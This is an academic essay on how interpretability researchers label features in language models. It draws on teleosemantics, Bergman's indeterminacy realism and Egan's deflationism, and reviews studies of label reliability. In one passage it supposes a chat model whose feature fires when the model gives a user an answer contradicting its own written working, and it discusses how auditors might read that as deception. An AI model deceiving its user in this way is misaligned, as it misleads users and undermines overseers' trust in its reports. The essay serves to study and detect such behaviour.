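Basic teleosemantics rules out some answers to what the frog's state represents, but it doesn't decide between a fly, food, and a small dark moving thing. A pellet from an air gun can trigger the same response, but snapping at pellets never helped any frog survive, so the state doesn't represent pellets. Past frogs did well because the state was active when small dark things moved by, many of those things were flies, and flies are food. These three facts are parts of one explanation, and each sets a standard for when the state is correct.

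Karen Neander observed that such candidates form a series. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. She calls the contents at the start of the series "low" and those at the end "high". Low contents are close to what triggers the state, and high contents are close to what makes the response worthwhile.

Neander argues for low contents, such as "small dark moving thing". When a frog snaps at an inedible speck, its eyes and brain are working as evolution shaped them, so it seems odd to say that the frog has made an error. The frog also can't tell flies from other specks. Neander's view also fits the usual theories in vision science, on which the brain represents visible properties before invisible ones, such as being nutritious. But there are even lower contents. The frog tracks small dark things by way of a pattern of light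 on its retina, and hardly anyone wants to say that it represents its own retina. Neander has proposed a way to rule out these lower contents, though several critics think it fails.

Millikan argues for high contents. Representations exist to guide other systems, which she calls their consumers, so their content should be whatever must be true for the consumers to succeed. The frog's digestive system succeeds when the tongue brings back food, whatever pattern of light led to the catch. But success also depends on many other conditions, such as the fly not carrying an infection and there being no crow nearby about to eat the frog. It is hard to see why the content wouldn't include these conditions too, and "uninfected food with no crow nearby" is an implausible thing for a frog to represent.

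Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures, raises a different problem for Millikan. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy the state so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But these kimu would happily walk towards a red flag among a crowd of snorf, and Pietroski concludes that the state represents red. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory and insists that we should separate what a state represents from what causes it.

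One of Neander's arguments may be weaker for language models than for frogs. She grants that people often misrepresent things without malfunctioning, and attributes this to the way we build up our abilities through learning and inference, whereas the frog's response is presumably hard-wired. A language model's features are also learned, so if a feature responds to an honest passage about lie detectors without malfunctioning, that doesn't show that it represents only words.

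### Words of deceit, or someone deceiving

The frog's problem also arises for features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature was active on 1,000 passages late in training. Of these, 980 contained words of deceit, such as "lie", "fake" or "pretended". Of those, 700 described someone deceiving someone else. The other 280 had only the words, as in an advertisement for fake fur. In the remaining 20 passages, "lie" meant lying down.

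Suppose we also know how much the feature lowered the prediction loss on each passage. The average reduction was 0.30 in passages where someone was deceiving someone, perhaps because such passages tend to continue with suspicion, excuses or exposure. It was 0.02 in passages that had only the words, and zero in passages about lying down. Suppose, finally, that the text went on to reveal the deception in 400 of the 700 passages, and that the average reduction in those 400 was 0.50.

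| Label | Active passages that fit the label | Average fall in loss on those passages |
|---|---|---|
| One of the tokens that activate the feature | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| Words of deceit | 980 | 0.22 |
| Someone deceives someone | 700 | 0.30 |
| Someone deceives someone, and the text reveals it | 400 | 0.50 |

Manolo Martínez, whom Bergman cites, describes choosing between low and high contents as choosing which of two quantities to maximise. Low contents maximise the probability that the state is correct, given that it is active. On this measure, "words of deceit" scores 98% and "someone deceives someone" scores 70%. High contents maximise the expected benefit when the state is correct. On this measure, "someone deceives someone" scores higher, at 0.30 against 0.22, and the 700 passages it fits account for about 97% of the total fall in loss. So the label that is most often true when the feature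 is active differs from the label that is most useful to the model when true.

The choice of content changes what counts as an error. If the feature represents words of deceit, it was right about the fake fur, but if it represents someone deceiving someone, it misrepresented that passage and 299 others. Each standard can also lead past the content we might want. The first leads to a bare list of tokens, which fits all 1,000 passages, much as Neander's view threatens to lead to the frog's retina. The second leads to deception that the text goes on to reveal, and adding more conditions could make the benefit larger still.

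Auto-interpretation tends to favour low contents. Its usual scores reward a label for predicting where the feature is active, so "words of deceit" will tend to score better here, as long as the feature is active on nearly all such words. A score based on the fall in loss might favour the other label. This doesn't make the usual scores wrong, but a high score can't settle what the feature represents, because the choice of scoring method already favours one kind of content.

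Artiga proposes a rule for choosing among candidate contents. He starts from Millikan's idea that a state's content must help explain the success of whatever uses the state. Several candidates usually meet this condition, so he picks the one that best explains why the others occur together. His example is a set of dragonfly neurons that respond to small moving targets. If we pretend that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, being a mosquito explains why the target is both small and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. By Artiga's rule, the neurons therefore represent a mosquito.

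Under Artiga's rule, our feature seems to represent "someone deceives someone". The fraud in a news report explains why the report contains words of deceit and why it goes on to describe an arrest. Fiction is less clear, because a novelist who decides to write about a betrayal chooses the deed, the words and the eventual discovery. "A story of betrayal" might therefore explain the words and the discovery better than the deed does. A model learns from both kinds of text, and the rule may yield different contents for them.

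The comparison with the frog is also imperfect, because the frog's stomach needs real food, while the prediction loss depends only on text. Predicting a report of a fraud that never happened can lower the loss as much as predicting a true one. As far as text prediction goes, then, the high label should be "the text describes someone deceiving someone", which concerns the text rather than the world. Harding mentions a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later phases of training give models tasks that involve the world. If so, those phases could give a feature content that extends beyond text.

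Fred Dretske proposed another way to get beyond the triggers. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water without oxygen, and it is unclear whether the magnets indicate the direction of the magnetic field or the lack of oxygen. Dretske argued that a system represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of cues covers them all. This looks promising for a feature that picks up deception from words in one passage and from a mismatch between a character's thoughts and speech in another. But Barry Loewer objected that an animal's list of cues is complete when it dies, because it stops learning. A language model's list is complete as soon as its developers stop training it. Dretske could appeal to the cues the model would have learned with more training, although Loewer wasn't sure this works even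 for animals.

Teleosemantics thus excludes the contrived label about rhyme and explains how our feature can be wrong. But it leaves several labels, ranging from words to deeds, and its defenders don't agree on the further principle needed to pick one. Bergman himself thinks we should stop looking for such a principle.

### Whether structure can fix content

We could look at how a whole set of states fits together instead of asking what each one tracks. Williams and colleagues point to theories on which a set of states represents a domain because relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. A single dot on a sheet of paper could stand for any town, but if a map has forty dots spaced like forty towns, there may be only one way to match the dots to the towns. Similarly, a "deception" feature might owe its content partly to its place among features for error, trust, fiction and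 secrecy.

Such correspondences are too easy to find. The forty dots might also match the positions of forty stars. One remedy is to count only the correspondences that the system has come to exploit, which brings back use and history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea treats both correlation and correspondence as relations that can support representation when internal processes use them to perform some task. Mallory similarly notes in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways that the operations on it are not sensitive to. If researchers find that a model's features form a neat pattern, they still have to show that later layers use it.

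Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, makes a bolder claim for structure and tests it. He measures the ambiguity of a representation $R$ by the conditional entropy of its possible interpretations $I$:

$$H(I \mid R) = -\sum_{r} p(r) \sum_{i} p(i \mid r) \log_2 p(i \mid r)$$

This is the average uncertainty about the interpretation that remains once we know the representation. With ten equally likely interpretations, it can be as high as $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. It is zero if the representation leaves only one possible interpretation.

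The experiment used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, each with ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tested whether he could tell from the connections alone which neuron stands for which digit. For each network, he computed how similar the incoming weights are for every pair of output neurons, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons he had left in a known order. Then, for each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 possible orders and kept the one that brought its table closest to the average.

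For networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, the matching identified every output neuron correctly. For networks with standard training, it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits. Lässig repeated the matching in dropout networks with fewer output neurons. With only two, it did no better than chance, because the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Its advantage over chance grew with each neuron he added. A structural theory would predict this, since a larger pattern fits fewer interpretations.

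Lässig concludes that in dropout networks the structure completely determines what each output neuron represents. The results also fit the more modest conclusion that networks trained in similar ways develop similar structures. The method can match neurons to digits because the output neurons of the five reference networks are already labelled with their digits. Without those labels, the ten-by-ten table would show which neurons resemble each other, but not which digit each one represents. If a network were trained on ten invented symbols that resemble one another in the same pattern as the digits do, the method would wrongly label every output neuron as a digit, with the same confidence.

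Lässig anticipates part of this objection. He replies that his method finds structure already in the networks, rather than imposing a convention as a file format does, and that it carries over between networks with different hidden layers. He also concedes that he actually measured $H(I \mid R, C)$, the ambiguity that remains once we know the context $C$, which includes the kind of network and the data it learned from. He expects that a decoder could learn to infer the context too. One of his decoders could tell from the weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or clothing. But that decoder had only two options and had learned from labelled examples of both, so the result falls well short of showing that content can be read off with no context.

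The networks with standard training are a bigger problem for the claim that connections fix content. Their output neuron for seven is active on sevens, and training adjusted the weights whenever it wasn't. By Harding's criteria and by basic teleosemantics, it represents sevens just as the corresponding neuron in a dropout network does. Yet on Lässig's measure, 38% accuracy leaves a great deal of ambiguity. The measure also gives the opposite ranking for input neurons. A decoder predicting how far each neuron's pixel is from the centre of the image explained 84% of the variance in standard networks and 70% in dropout networks. Lässig has no firm explanation for the reversal. It is less strange if dropout changes how alike networks come out in each layer, rather than how determinate their content is.

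So the experiment is better evidence about underdetermination than about indeterminacy. It measures how much an observer can work out from a network's connections with the help of other networks whose labels are already known. If this worked for language models, it could be useful, because researchers could transfer labels from one model to another without collecting new activations. But the transferred labels would only be as good as the originals. If the first model's feature were indeterminate between words of deceit and someone deceiving, like the one in our example, its counterpart would be indeterminate too, even if the two matched perfectly.

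## The case that indeterminacy is real but does no harm

A feature's use and training history may fit several possible contents and give no reason to prefer one. Bergman thinks a theory of content that yields this result may be right, because some internal states really do lack a single content. He calls this position indeterminacy realism. Most philosophers would count the result as a fault in the theory. If Bergman's position holds for features, "this feature represents deception" can be true enough to rely on for some purposes, even though nothing makes "deception" the only correct label.

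### Bergman's argument

Bergman developed the position for simple animal states such as the frog's. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Vagueness is a real indeterminacy in meaning, and language works well in spite of it.
2. The indeterminacy that teleosemantics leaves in the frog's state resembles vagueness, so it needn't destroy content either.
3. Theorists can't agree even on which content the right theory should assign to such a state.
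4. The best explanation of their disagreement is that the state has no single content.
5. States that take part in inference may still have determinate contents, so the conclusion doesn't spread to human beliefs.

Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to become bald, but it is plainly wrong to apply the word "bald" to a man with a full head of hair or to an electron. The word has a limited range of possible meanings. Bergman contrasts this with Kripke's "quus" problem, which would permit any future use of a word and so leave it with no meaning. The frog's state is more like "bald", since its possible contents form a short series from what triggers the state to what makes the response worthwhile. Bergman imagines a sentence with the same indeterminacy, where nothing settles whether it means "there's a fly over there" or "there's a small dark moving thing over there". A talking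 frog that heard it could still decide what to do.

The disagreement in step 3 is between Millikan's high contents, which make better sense of an animal's behaviour, and Neander's low ones, which match what the animal can tell apart. The two sides have no neutral way to weigh these considerations, because they disagree about the weighting itself. Yet nobody proposes that the frog represents distant helicopters. Bergman infers that each side has identified a real standard that applies to the state, and that they differ only over which one to call "the content". He suggests that the state has several contents at once, each useful for explaining something different.

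People can also disagree because they don't yet have the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* warns that people who wrongly declare a question indeterminate stop looking for the answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where its ribs end, though the question of where it begins can sound indeterminate. Bergman's case for indeterminacy is stronger, because the rival theorists already agree on the facts about the frog. Researchers who disagree about a feature's label often don't have the facts yet, so their disagreement is no evidence that the feature's content is indeterminate.

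In support of step 5, Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If its state represented small dark moving things, the frog would now fail to represent some that were there. Learning would have made it worse at representing, although it now swallows fewer pellets. It seems better to say that the state represented flies or food all along. This argues against low contents, which are close to the trigger. Very specific high contents become less plausible when many processes use a state for different purposes, because no single response then determines what has to be true for success. The belief that it is raining can lead someone to pack an umbrella or cancel a picnic, and in both cases the action helps because it is raining. Bergman calls this part of his argument "somewhat impressionistic", and he reports Peter Schulte's objection that learning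 may have changed the content of the frog's state.

Language models probably contain features of both kinds. A feature near the output that only makes a few words more likely is much like the frog's state. Another feature might respond both to the word "lie" and to deceit that the model has to infer from a plot, and later layers might use it to answer questions, continue stories and predict how a character will react. By Bergman's reasoning, the second feature should have fewer possible contents. Researchers can investigate how many kinds of evidence activate a feature and how many processes use it, so the extent of its indeterminacy is partly an empirical question.

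### Two criteria for an indeterminate theory

Some indeterminate theories are simply bad. Take a theory on which a thought represents every fact that helped to cause it. Someone visiting his parents for Christmas thinks that his mother is tall, and the visit prompted the thought. On this theory, the thought represents his visit as well as his mother's height. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, uses this example and proposes two criteria for judging any theory of content, determinate or not:

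- Theoretical adequacy: the theory accounts for the work that content does in our explanations.
- Extensional adequacy: the theory accounts for the contents that people actually attribute.

Bergman expects content to set a standard that a state can fail to meet, to make sense of behaviour, and to identify what the state indicates. He argues that several contents can meet these expectations together. The frog's state is a more reliable sign of a speck than of an insect, but the frog's snapping makes more sense if the state represents an insect. Someone who knows both contents therefore understands the state better than someone who knows only one. The argument would fail if the contents were "an insect is there" and "no insect is there", since no state could indicate both.

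Under the second criterion, a theory that assigns both "speck" and "insect" can explain why theorists have given both answers. Basic teleosemantics also allows the pattern of light on the frog's retina as a content, which fits the criterion less well. Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate such contents or narrow the theory to exclude them. Human beliefs are a harder case still, because people largely agree about what those beliefs represent, so a theory that gave them several contents would be wrong.

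The range of possible contents may also be wider than the comparison with "bald" suggests. Bergman discusses Manolo Martínez's case of a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. Many rules for interpreting the frog's state give the same result for every speck that frogs have caught but different results for this one, so past success can't determine which rule is correct. Bergman replies, much as Artiga does, that we may prefer natural rules to contrived ones. The same problem arises when a feature activates on a kind of text absent from training, and its label there depends heavily on this preference.

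Bergman's later paper also gives up much of the comparison with vagueness. "Tall" seems to have no exact boundaries, but if we treated "my mother is tall" as having many precise contents, such as "she is at least 180.0 cm tall" and "she is at least 180.1 cm tall", the list would have to start and stop at exact heights. Bergman's lists do have exact boundaries, because a content is on a state's list whenever the state meets the theory's condition for having that content. The frog's state definitely meets several of these conditions, whereas for any exact height it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition. He concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. Vague words still show that imprecise representations can be useful, but the claim that content is indeterminate now has to rest on the disagreement among theorists and on how well indeterminate theories meet the two criteria.

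### Which claims about a feature are true

If a feature has several possible contents, researchers need a rule for what they can truthfully say about it. Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, provides one by considering every admissible way of making a vague expression precise. According to Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, a statement is super-true if it is true on all of them, super-false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise has no truth value. The imprecision doesn't matter when the statement has the same truth value on all of them.

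For features, we can replace the ways of making a word precise with admissible contents. Let $A(f)$ be the set of contents that all the facts together leave open for a feature $f$. A claim about what $f$ represents is then:

- determinately true if it is true on every content in $A(f)$;
- determinately false if it is false on every content in $A(f)$;
- neither true nor false if the contents in $A(f)$ give different answers.

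Suppose a chat model has a feature that is active on stories about fraud, and also when the model gives a user an answer that contradicts its own written working. The feature was useful first for predicting the stories and later for producing answers that raters liked. Suppose also that these facts leave exactly three admissible contents, which are the headings of the middle columns in this table.

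| Claim about the feature | "The text is about deceit" | "Someone is deceiving someone" | "The model is deceiving its user" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns deceit rather than bananas | True | True | True | Determinately true |
| It represents the model's own deceiving | False | False | True | Neither |
| It represents bananas | False | False | False | Determinately false |
| It has one of these three contents | True | True | True | Determinately true |

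If the content is "someone is deceiving someone", the claim about the model's own deceiving is false, because that content doesn't single out the model. Similarly, "someone stole the car" doesn't identify the thief.

The last row is true even though no fact settles which of the three contents the feature has. Fine designed the framework in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* to handle connections of this kind. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and pink, "it is red" and "it is pink" may both lack a truth value, but "it is red or pink" is still true. An ordinary truth table can't give this result, because it works out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts.

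Supervaluation is stricter than Bergman's own suggestion, which makes it safer for published labels. If the feature has all three contents, as Bergman suggests, a researcher could truthfully report that it represents the model's own deceiving, and this would mislead anyone who took the report to exclude the other two contents.

The rule still depends on which contents count as admissible, which Varzi notes is notoriously hard to specify. Researchers may also mistake underdetermination for indeterminacy. If a further test would show that our feature responds only to talk of deceit, then the claim that it represents the model's own deceiving is false even before anyone runs the test.

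### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan goes further than Bergman and denies that a state's content is a fact about the state. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan treats the vehicles of representation as real and their content as a "gloss", an informal description that scientists add to a causal theory because it is useful. She illustrates the distinction with an adding machine, where one mapping groups physical states into numerals and another assigns numbers to the numerals. In interpretability, a sparse autoencoder provides the first kind of mapping, from activations to features, and labelling provides the second, from features to contents. When the contents concern things in the world, such as flies, Egan counts the second mapping as part of the gloss.

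On this account, the purpose of an explanation settles which content to use. A biologist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment can say "fly", and one who studies its visual system can say "small dark moving thing". Both can ignore "fly stage", because ordinary language already divides the world into flies. But they can't choose just any content. In Egan's example, interpreting a system's states as Dow Jones share prices would be justified only if the states tracked the market. Once scientists have chosen a gloss, a state can also be wrong relative to that gloss. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss.

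Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that uncertainty about exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't make their content depend entirely on our interests. She argues that some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works and its environment. Egan can accept part of this, since she says in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that pragmatic considerations supplement the objective determinants of content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, regard realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content as an uneasy combination. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science, content belongs to the theory itself.

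A reader commenting on Egan's precis raised the related difficulty that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the causal theory may not be separable from the gloss. Egan replied that scientists use content to describe what they want to explain, but the explanation itself needn't mention content. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they look for a deception feature, because they choose their test passages with deception already in mind. They can still explain the outputs by describing what activates the feature and what it causes.

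The main risk for safety research is that someone treats a gloss as a discovery. An auditor who cares about the model's honesty could label the imaginary feature "the model's own deceiving", since that is one of the things it tracks. A colleague who studies fiction could label it "fraud stories". If Egan is right, both labels may be legitimate, but the auditor's label gives no reason for alarm beyond the evidence it summarises, such as the feature's activity when an answer contradicts the model's working.

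### More than one way to divide the network

Researchers also have to choose which unit to label, because SAEs of different sizes can split the same subject into different numbers of features. Williams and colleagues argue that this looks like a failure only if we expect a network to have one true set of parts.

Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any single level as the only real one. They may take a neuron's firing as a basic step in one explanation and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. One way of dividing a network may be best for controlling its outputs, and another for detecting deception.

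Pluralism about parts doesn't imply that content is indeterminate, since each part could have a determinate content. But some claims about a model depend on how we divide it into parts. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for deceit, while an equally useful one has separate features for fraud, bluffing and white lies. "The model has a single feature for deceit" is then true on one division and false on the other, so extending the supervaluation rule to divisions would give it no truth value. Also, cells make up organs, but the features in a large dictionary may not make up those in a small one, so the comparison with biology is less reassuring than it seems.

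### The same-verdict test

Compatible contents can still call for different actions. Bergman's talking frog can act on its indeterminate sentence because most of the small dark moving things around it are flies. If someone nearby were firing an air gun, what the frog should do would depend on which of the two meanings its sentence had. The main objection to calling indeterminacy harmless is therefore that it is harmless only for uses in which all the admissible contents lead to the same conclusion.

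We can turn this objection into a test. For a use $u$ of a feature $f$, let $v_u(c)$ be the conclusion or action that would be right if the feature's content were $c$. Indeterminacy does no harm to that use if and only if

$$v_u(c) = v_u(c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in A(f)$$

To apply the test, a researcher writes down the decision that depends on the label, lists the admissible contents, and works out what she should decide under each one. If the answers match, she can use any of those contents as the label. If they differ, the label can't justify the decision.

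Indeterminacy in a feature's content can be harmless for one use of the feature and a problem for another. The invented feature that was active on 1,000 passages is an example, if "words of deceit" and "someone deceives someone" are both admissible contents. A researcher who wants to find passages to do with deceit, rather than cookery, can use this feature on either content. But she can't report a single error rate for it, because the rate is 2% if the content is "words of deceit" and 30% if it is "someone deceives someone", and no further measurement would settle which. She can still report that 280 of the passages contained words of deceit but no one deceiving anyone, because that is true on both contents.

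A use of a label can be justified even when the label is neither true nor false. In the chat model example, all three candidate contents might justify collecting more conversations where the feature is active. Almost every practical use is also justified under Quine's rival interpretations, since anyone who prevents an act of deception also prevents its temporal stages.

Labels cause more trouble when people use them in place of the data. Someone who knows what activates the invented feature can predict that it will be active on an advertisement for fake fur, whatever the feature's content is, but someone who has only the label "someone deceives someone" would expect it to be inactive. For prediction, then, the indeterminacy may be harmless to the researcher who studied the feature but not to a colleague who reads only the label.

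Researchers can run the test without first deciding which contents are admissible, by including every content they haven't ruled out. If the verdict is the same under all of them, it will stay the same when further evidence or a better theory of content shortens the list. If the verdict differs, it may be worth looking for evidence that rules some of them out. Even when the verdict is the same across the whole list, it could still differ under a content that nobody thought of.

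## Whether evidence from activations can decide between rival labels

Researchers can rule out some rival labels for a feature by running more text through the model. How many they rule out depends on which text they choose. They usually choose the passages that activate the feature most, and these rule out few labels. Some labels look right only because nobody has yet run a passage that would count against them.

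### What the strongest activations leave out

The label "coffee" implies that the feature is active on passages about coffee and inactive on other passages. Researchers can't test the first half of this using only passages that activate the feature, because that selection excludes any passage about coffee on which the feature is inactive.

Activating examples can include false alarms, which are passages that activate the feature but have nothing to do with coffee. But false alarms may be rarest among the strongest activations. For example, the label "Arabic script" fits nearly all of its feature's strongest activations and far fewer of the weak ones, so someone who saw only the strongest would think the label almost perfect.

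Weak activations are also hard to interpret. They may reflect a faint form of the same concept, a different concept that overlaps with the feature's direction, or noise. Some newer SAEs give each feature a threshold and record zero for anything below it. This removes the weakest activations, but a passage that fell just short of the threshold then looks the same as one that had no effect.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs became a standard tool for language models. The sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model, often seemed to share one simple idea. When the researchers took the sentences from a different body of text, the same neuron seemed to stand for a different idea.

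### How many passages are enough

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ passages about coffee at random and finds the feature active on all of them. If the feature's true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, she can rule out any miss rate that would make the chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

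After 30 passages about coffee without a miss, the feature could still miss about 10% of such passages, and after 300, about 1%. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passages on coffee with no misses. The passages also have to be independent, so ten paragraphs from one article provide less evidence than ten from different articles.

If two rival labels disagree on one passage in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 random passages for a 95% chance of including at least one on which they disagree. If she knows both labels, she can write such a passage in a minute. Testing her own passage can show that a label is wrong, but not how often it fails on ordinary text, so she may need to test random passages too.

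The bound holds only for the kind of text she sampled, so three hundred English passages without a miss do not bound the miss rate in Serbian.

### The same meaning in another script

An auditor who relies on a label may assume that it holds in every language the model can process. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The test makes use of the fact that people write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin without loss, so the script can change while every word stays the same. The method was as follows:

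1. Collect 300 sentences in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Have a language model reword them, and have native speakers check and correct the rewordings.
2. Find the features that are active on both the English original of a sentence and its reworded Russian version. The two have no script, language or wording in common, so these features probably respond to something in the meaning.
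3. Look up each feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and keep only labels that describe content rather than, say, an alphabet.
4. Run the other versions of the sentence through the model, and count a miss whenever the feature is inactive.

The table gives the miss rates at the four layers, out of 62, for which labels were available.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
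|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate about four times as often on Serbian translations as on English paraphrases, averaged across the Cyrillic and Latin scripts. They failed 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but at layer 16 there was no clear difference between the scripts. The same features were inactive 77% to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they do respond to content to some extent.

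Karne warns that the gaps between languages are upper bounds. The reworded English and original Russian sentences are closely related to the ones used to select the features, but no Serbian sentence was used to select them. This makes the features look more reliable in English and Russian than they are. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem.

The miss rates are also hard to interpret because Karne recorded feature activations only at the last token of each sentence. If a feature for Olympic athletes was active on an athlete's name but not at the end of the sentence, that counted as a miss. The same rule applied to every version, but few labels imply that a feature will be active at the end of a sentence.

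In some misses, the sentence doesn't contain the concept in the feature's label, so the feature didn't fail to detect it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A feature labelled "musical instruments" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about how to move a bow, which does look like a missed concept. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It was active on the English version, which doesn't mention preparing for emergencies either, so the label already didn't fit the feature's activity in English.

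Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. The pattern fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in the figures Karne cites, and Serbian only 0.2–0.27%. A random sample of 300 web pages has about an even chance of containing no Serbian, so scores based on ordinary web text are unlikely to expose the problem.

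### Features that follow letters instead of topics

Some labels name a topic when the feature responds to a string of letters. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a feature in layer 29 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to coffee". It activated on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". When they suppressed the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

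Another feature, in layer 18 of the same model, is labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, so it seems to follow the topic. The two labels are almost the same, so they don't show that one feature follows a topic and the other a token. The explainer probably produced "coffee" for the layer 29 feature because the token "coff" is usually the start of "coffee", so the topic and the token would occur together in nearly all the examples it was given.

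Ronge and colleagues found a similar fault in a feature label that mentions exposure to hazards or influential experiences. The feature was also active on a sentence about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so their study shows that such faulty labels exist but not how common they are.

Sometimes researchers can see what is wrong with a feature's label only by looking at a second feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting SAE features, which pairs features with similar directions. Three experts tried it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. One expert saw that feature 13143 was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Feature 13143 therefore seemed to cover words beginning with "sta", except for "state".

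The label "words beginning with 'sta'" fits all the activating examples of feature 13143, because a passage whose only "sta" word is "state" would never be among them. The expert noticed this exception only by comparing the two features. This was one person's judgement from a small set of examples, and running "state" and many other "sta" words through the model would test it. Someone who used feature 13143 to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss "state" without any sign of an error.

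### Good scores in untrained networks

If a high label score showed that a feature represents something the model has learned, features from an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of randomised copy:

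- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, which are the vectors it uses to represent tokens.

Another control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the vectors for two occurrences of "papers" were unrelated. For each SAE, a language model labelled and scored 100 features.

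In many settings the randomised copies scored about as well as the trained models, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew, which may explain why Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

Random weights can produce such good scores because a randomised network still treats the same token the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words, which are easy to label. One feature in an untrained copy of the largest model was active on the word "papers", whether it meant reading material or sandpaper. Another randomised copy had a feature that was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labelled it as being about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", although the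 feature only tracked a string of letters.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from randomised models by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is zero if the feature is active on a single token, and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features were less tied to particular words. In the randomised copies, it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained models also had both high entropy and a good label score, which no features of the randomised copies had. The study therefore shows that a good average label score isn't enough to establish that trained models have meaningful features,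 though it doesn't show that they lack them.

A fully randomised network has no training history, and it doesn't perform any task well enough for its features to have a use. If use and training history determine content, its features represent nothing, yet their labels can score well. Researchers could label the features of a randomised copy of their own model and use those labels' scores as a baseline.

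### Contrastive examples

One remedy is to show the explainer passages on which the feature is inactive, chosen to be as similar as possible to those that activate it. For example, if the layer 29 coffee feature is inactive on passages about espresso that never use the word "coffee", those passages give the explainer a reason to prefer a label about the word.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, measured how much contrastive examples improve labels for image models. For each image that strongly activated a neuron or SAE feature, they found the most similar image with below-average activation. They gave both sets to a model that handles images and text, and asked what the activating images contain that the others don't. In one experiment with 600 labels for 200 features, contrastive examples increased the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529.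 The labels also agreed significantly better with the features' activations for all but one of the labelling models, with the largest gain above 18%.

They use the same idea to choose a label from a list. Their method represents images and labels as vectors in the same space, where an image lies close to the words that describe it. If $a$ is the vector of an activating image and $c$ that of its contrasting image, both of length one, they compute

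$$v = a - \gamma\,(a \cdot c)\,c$$

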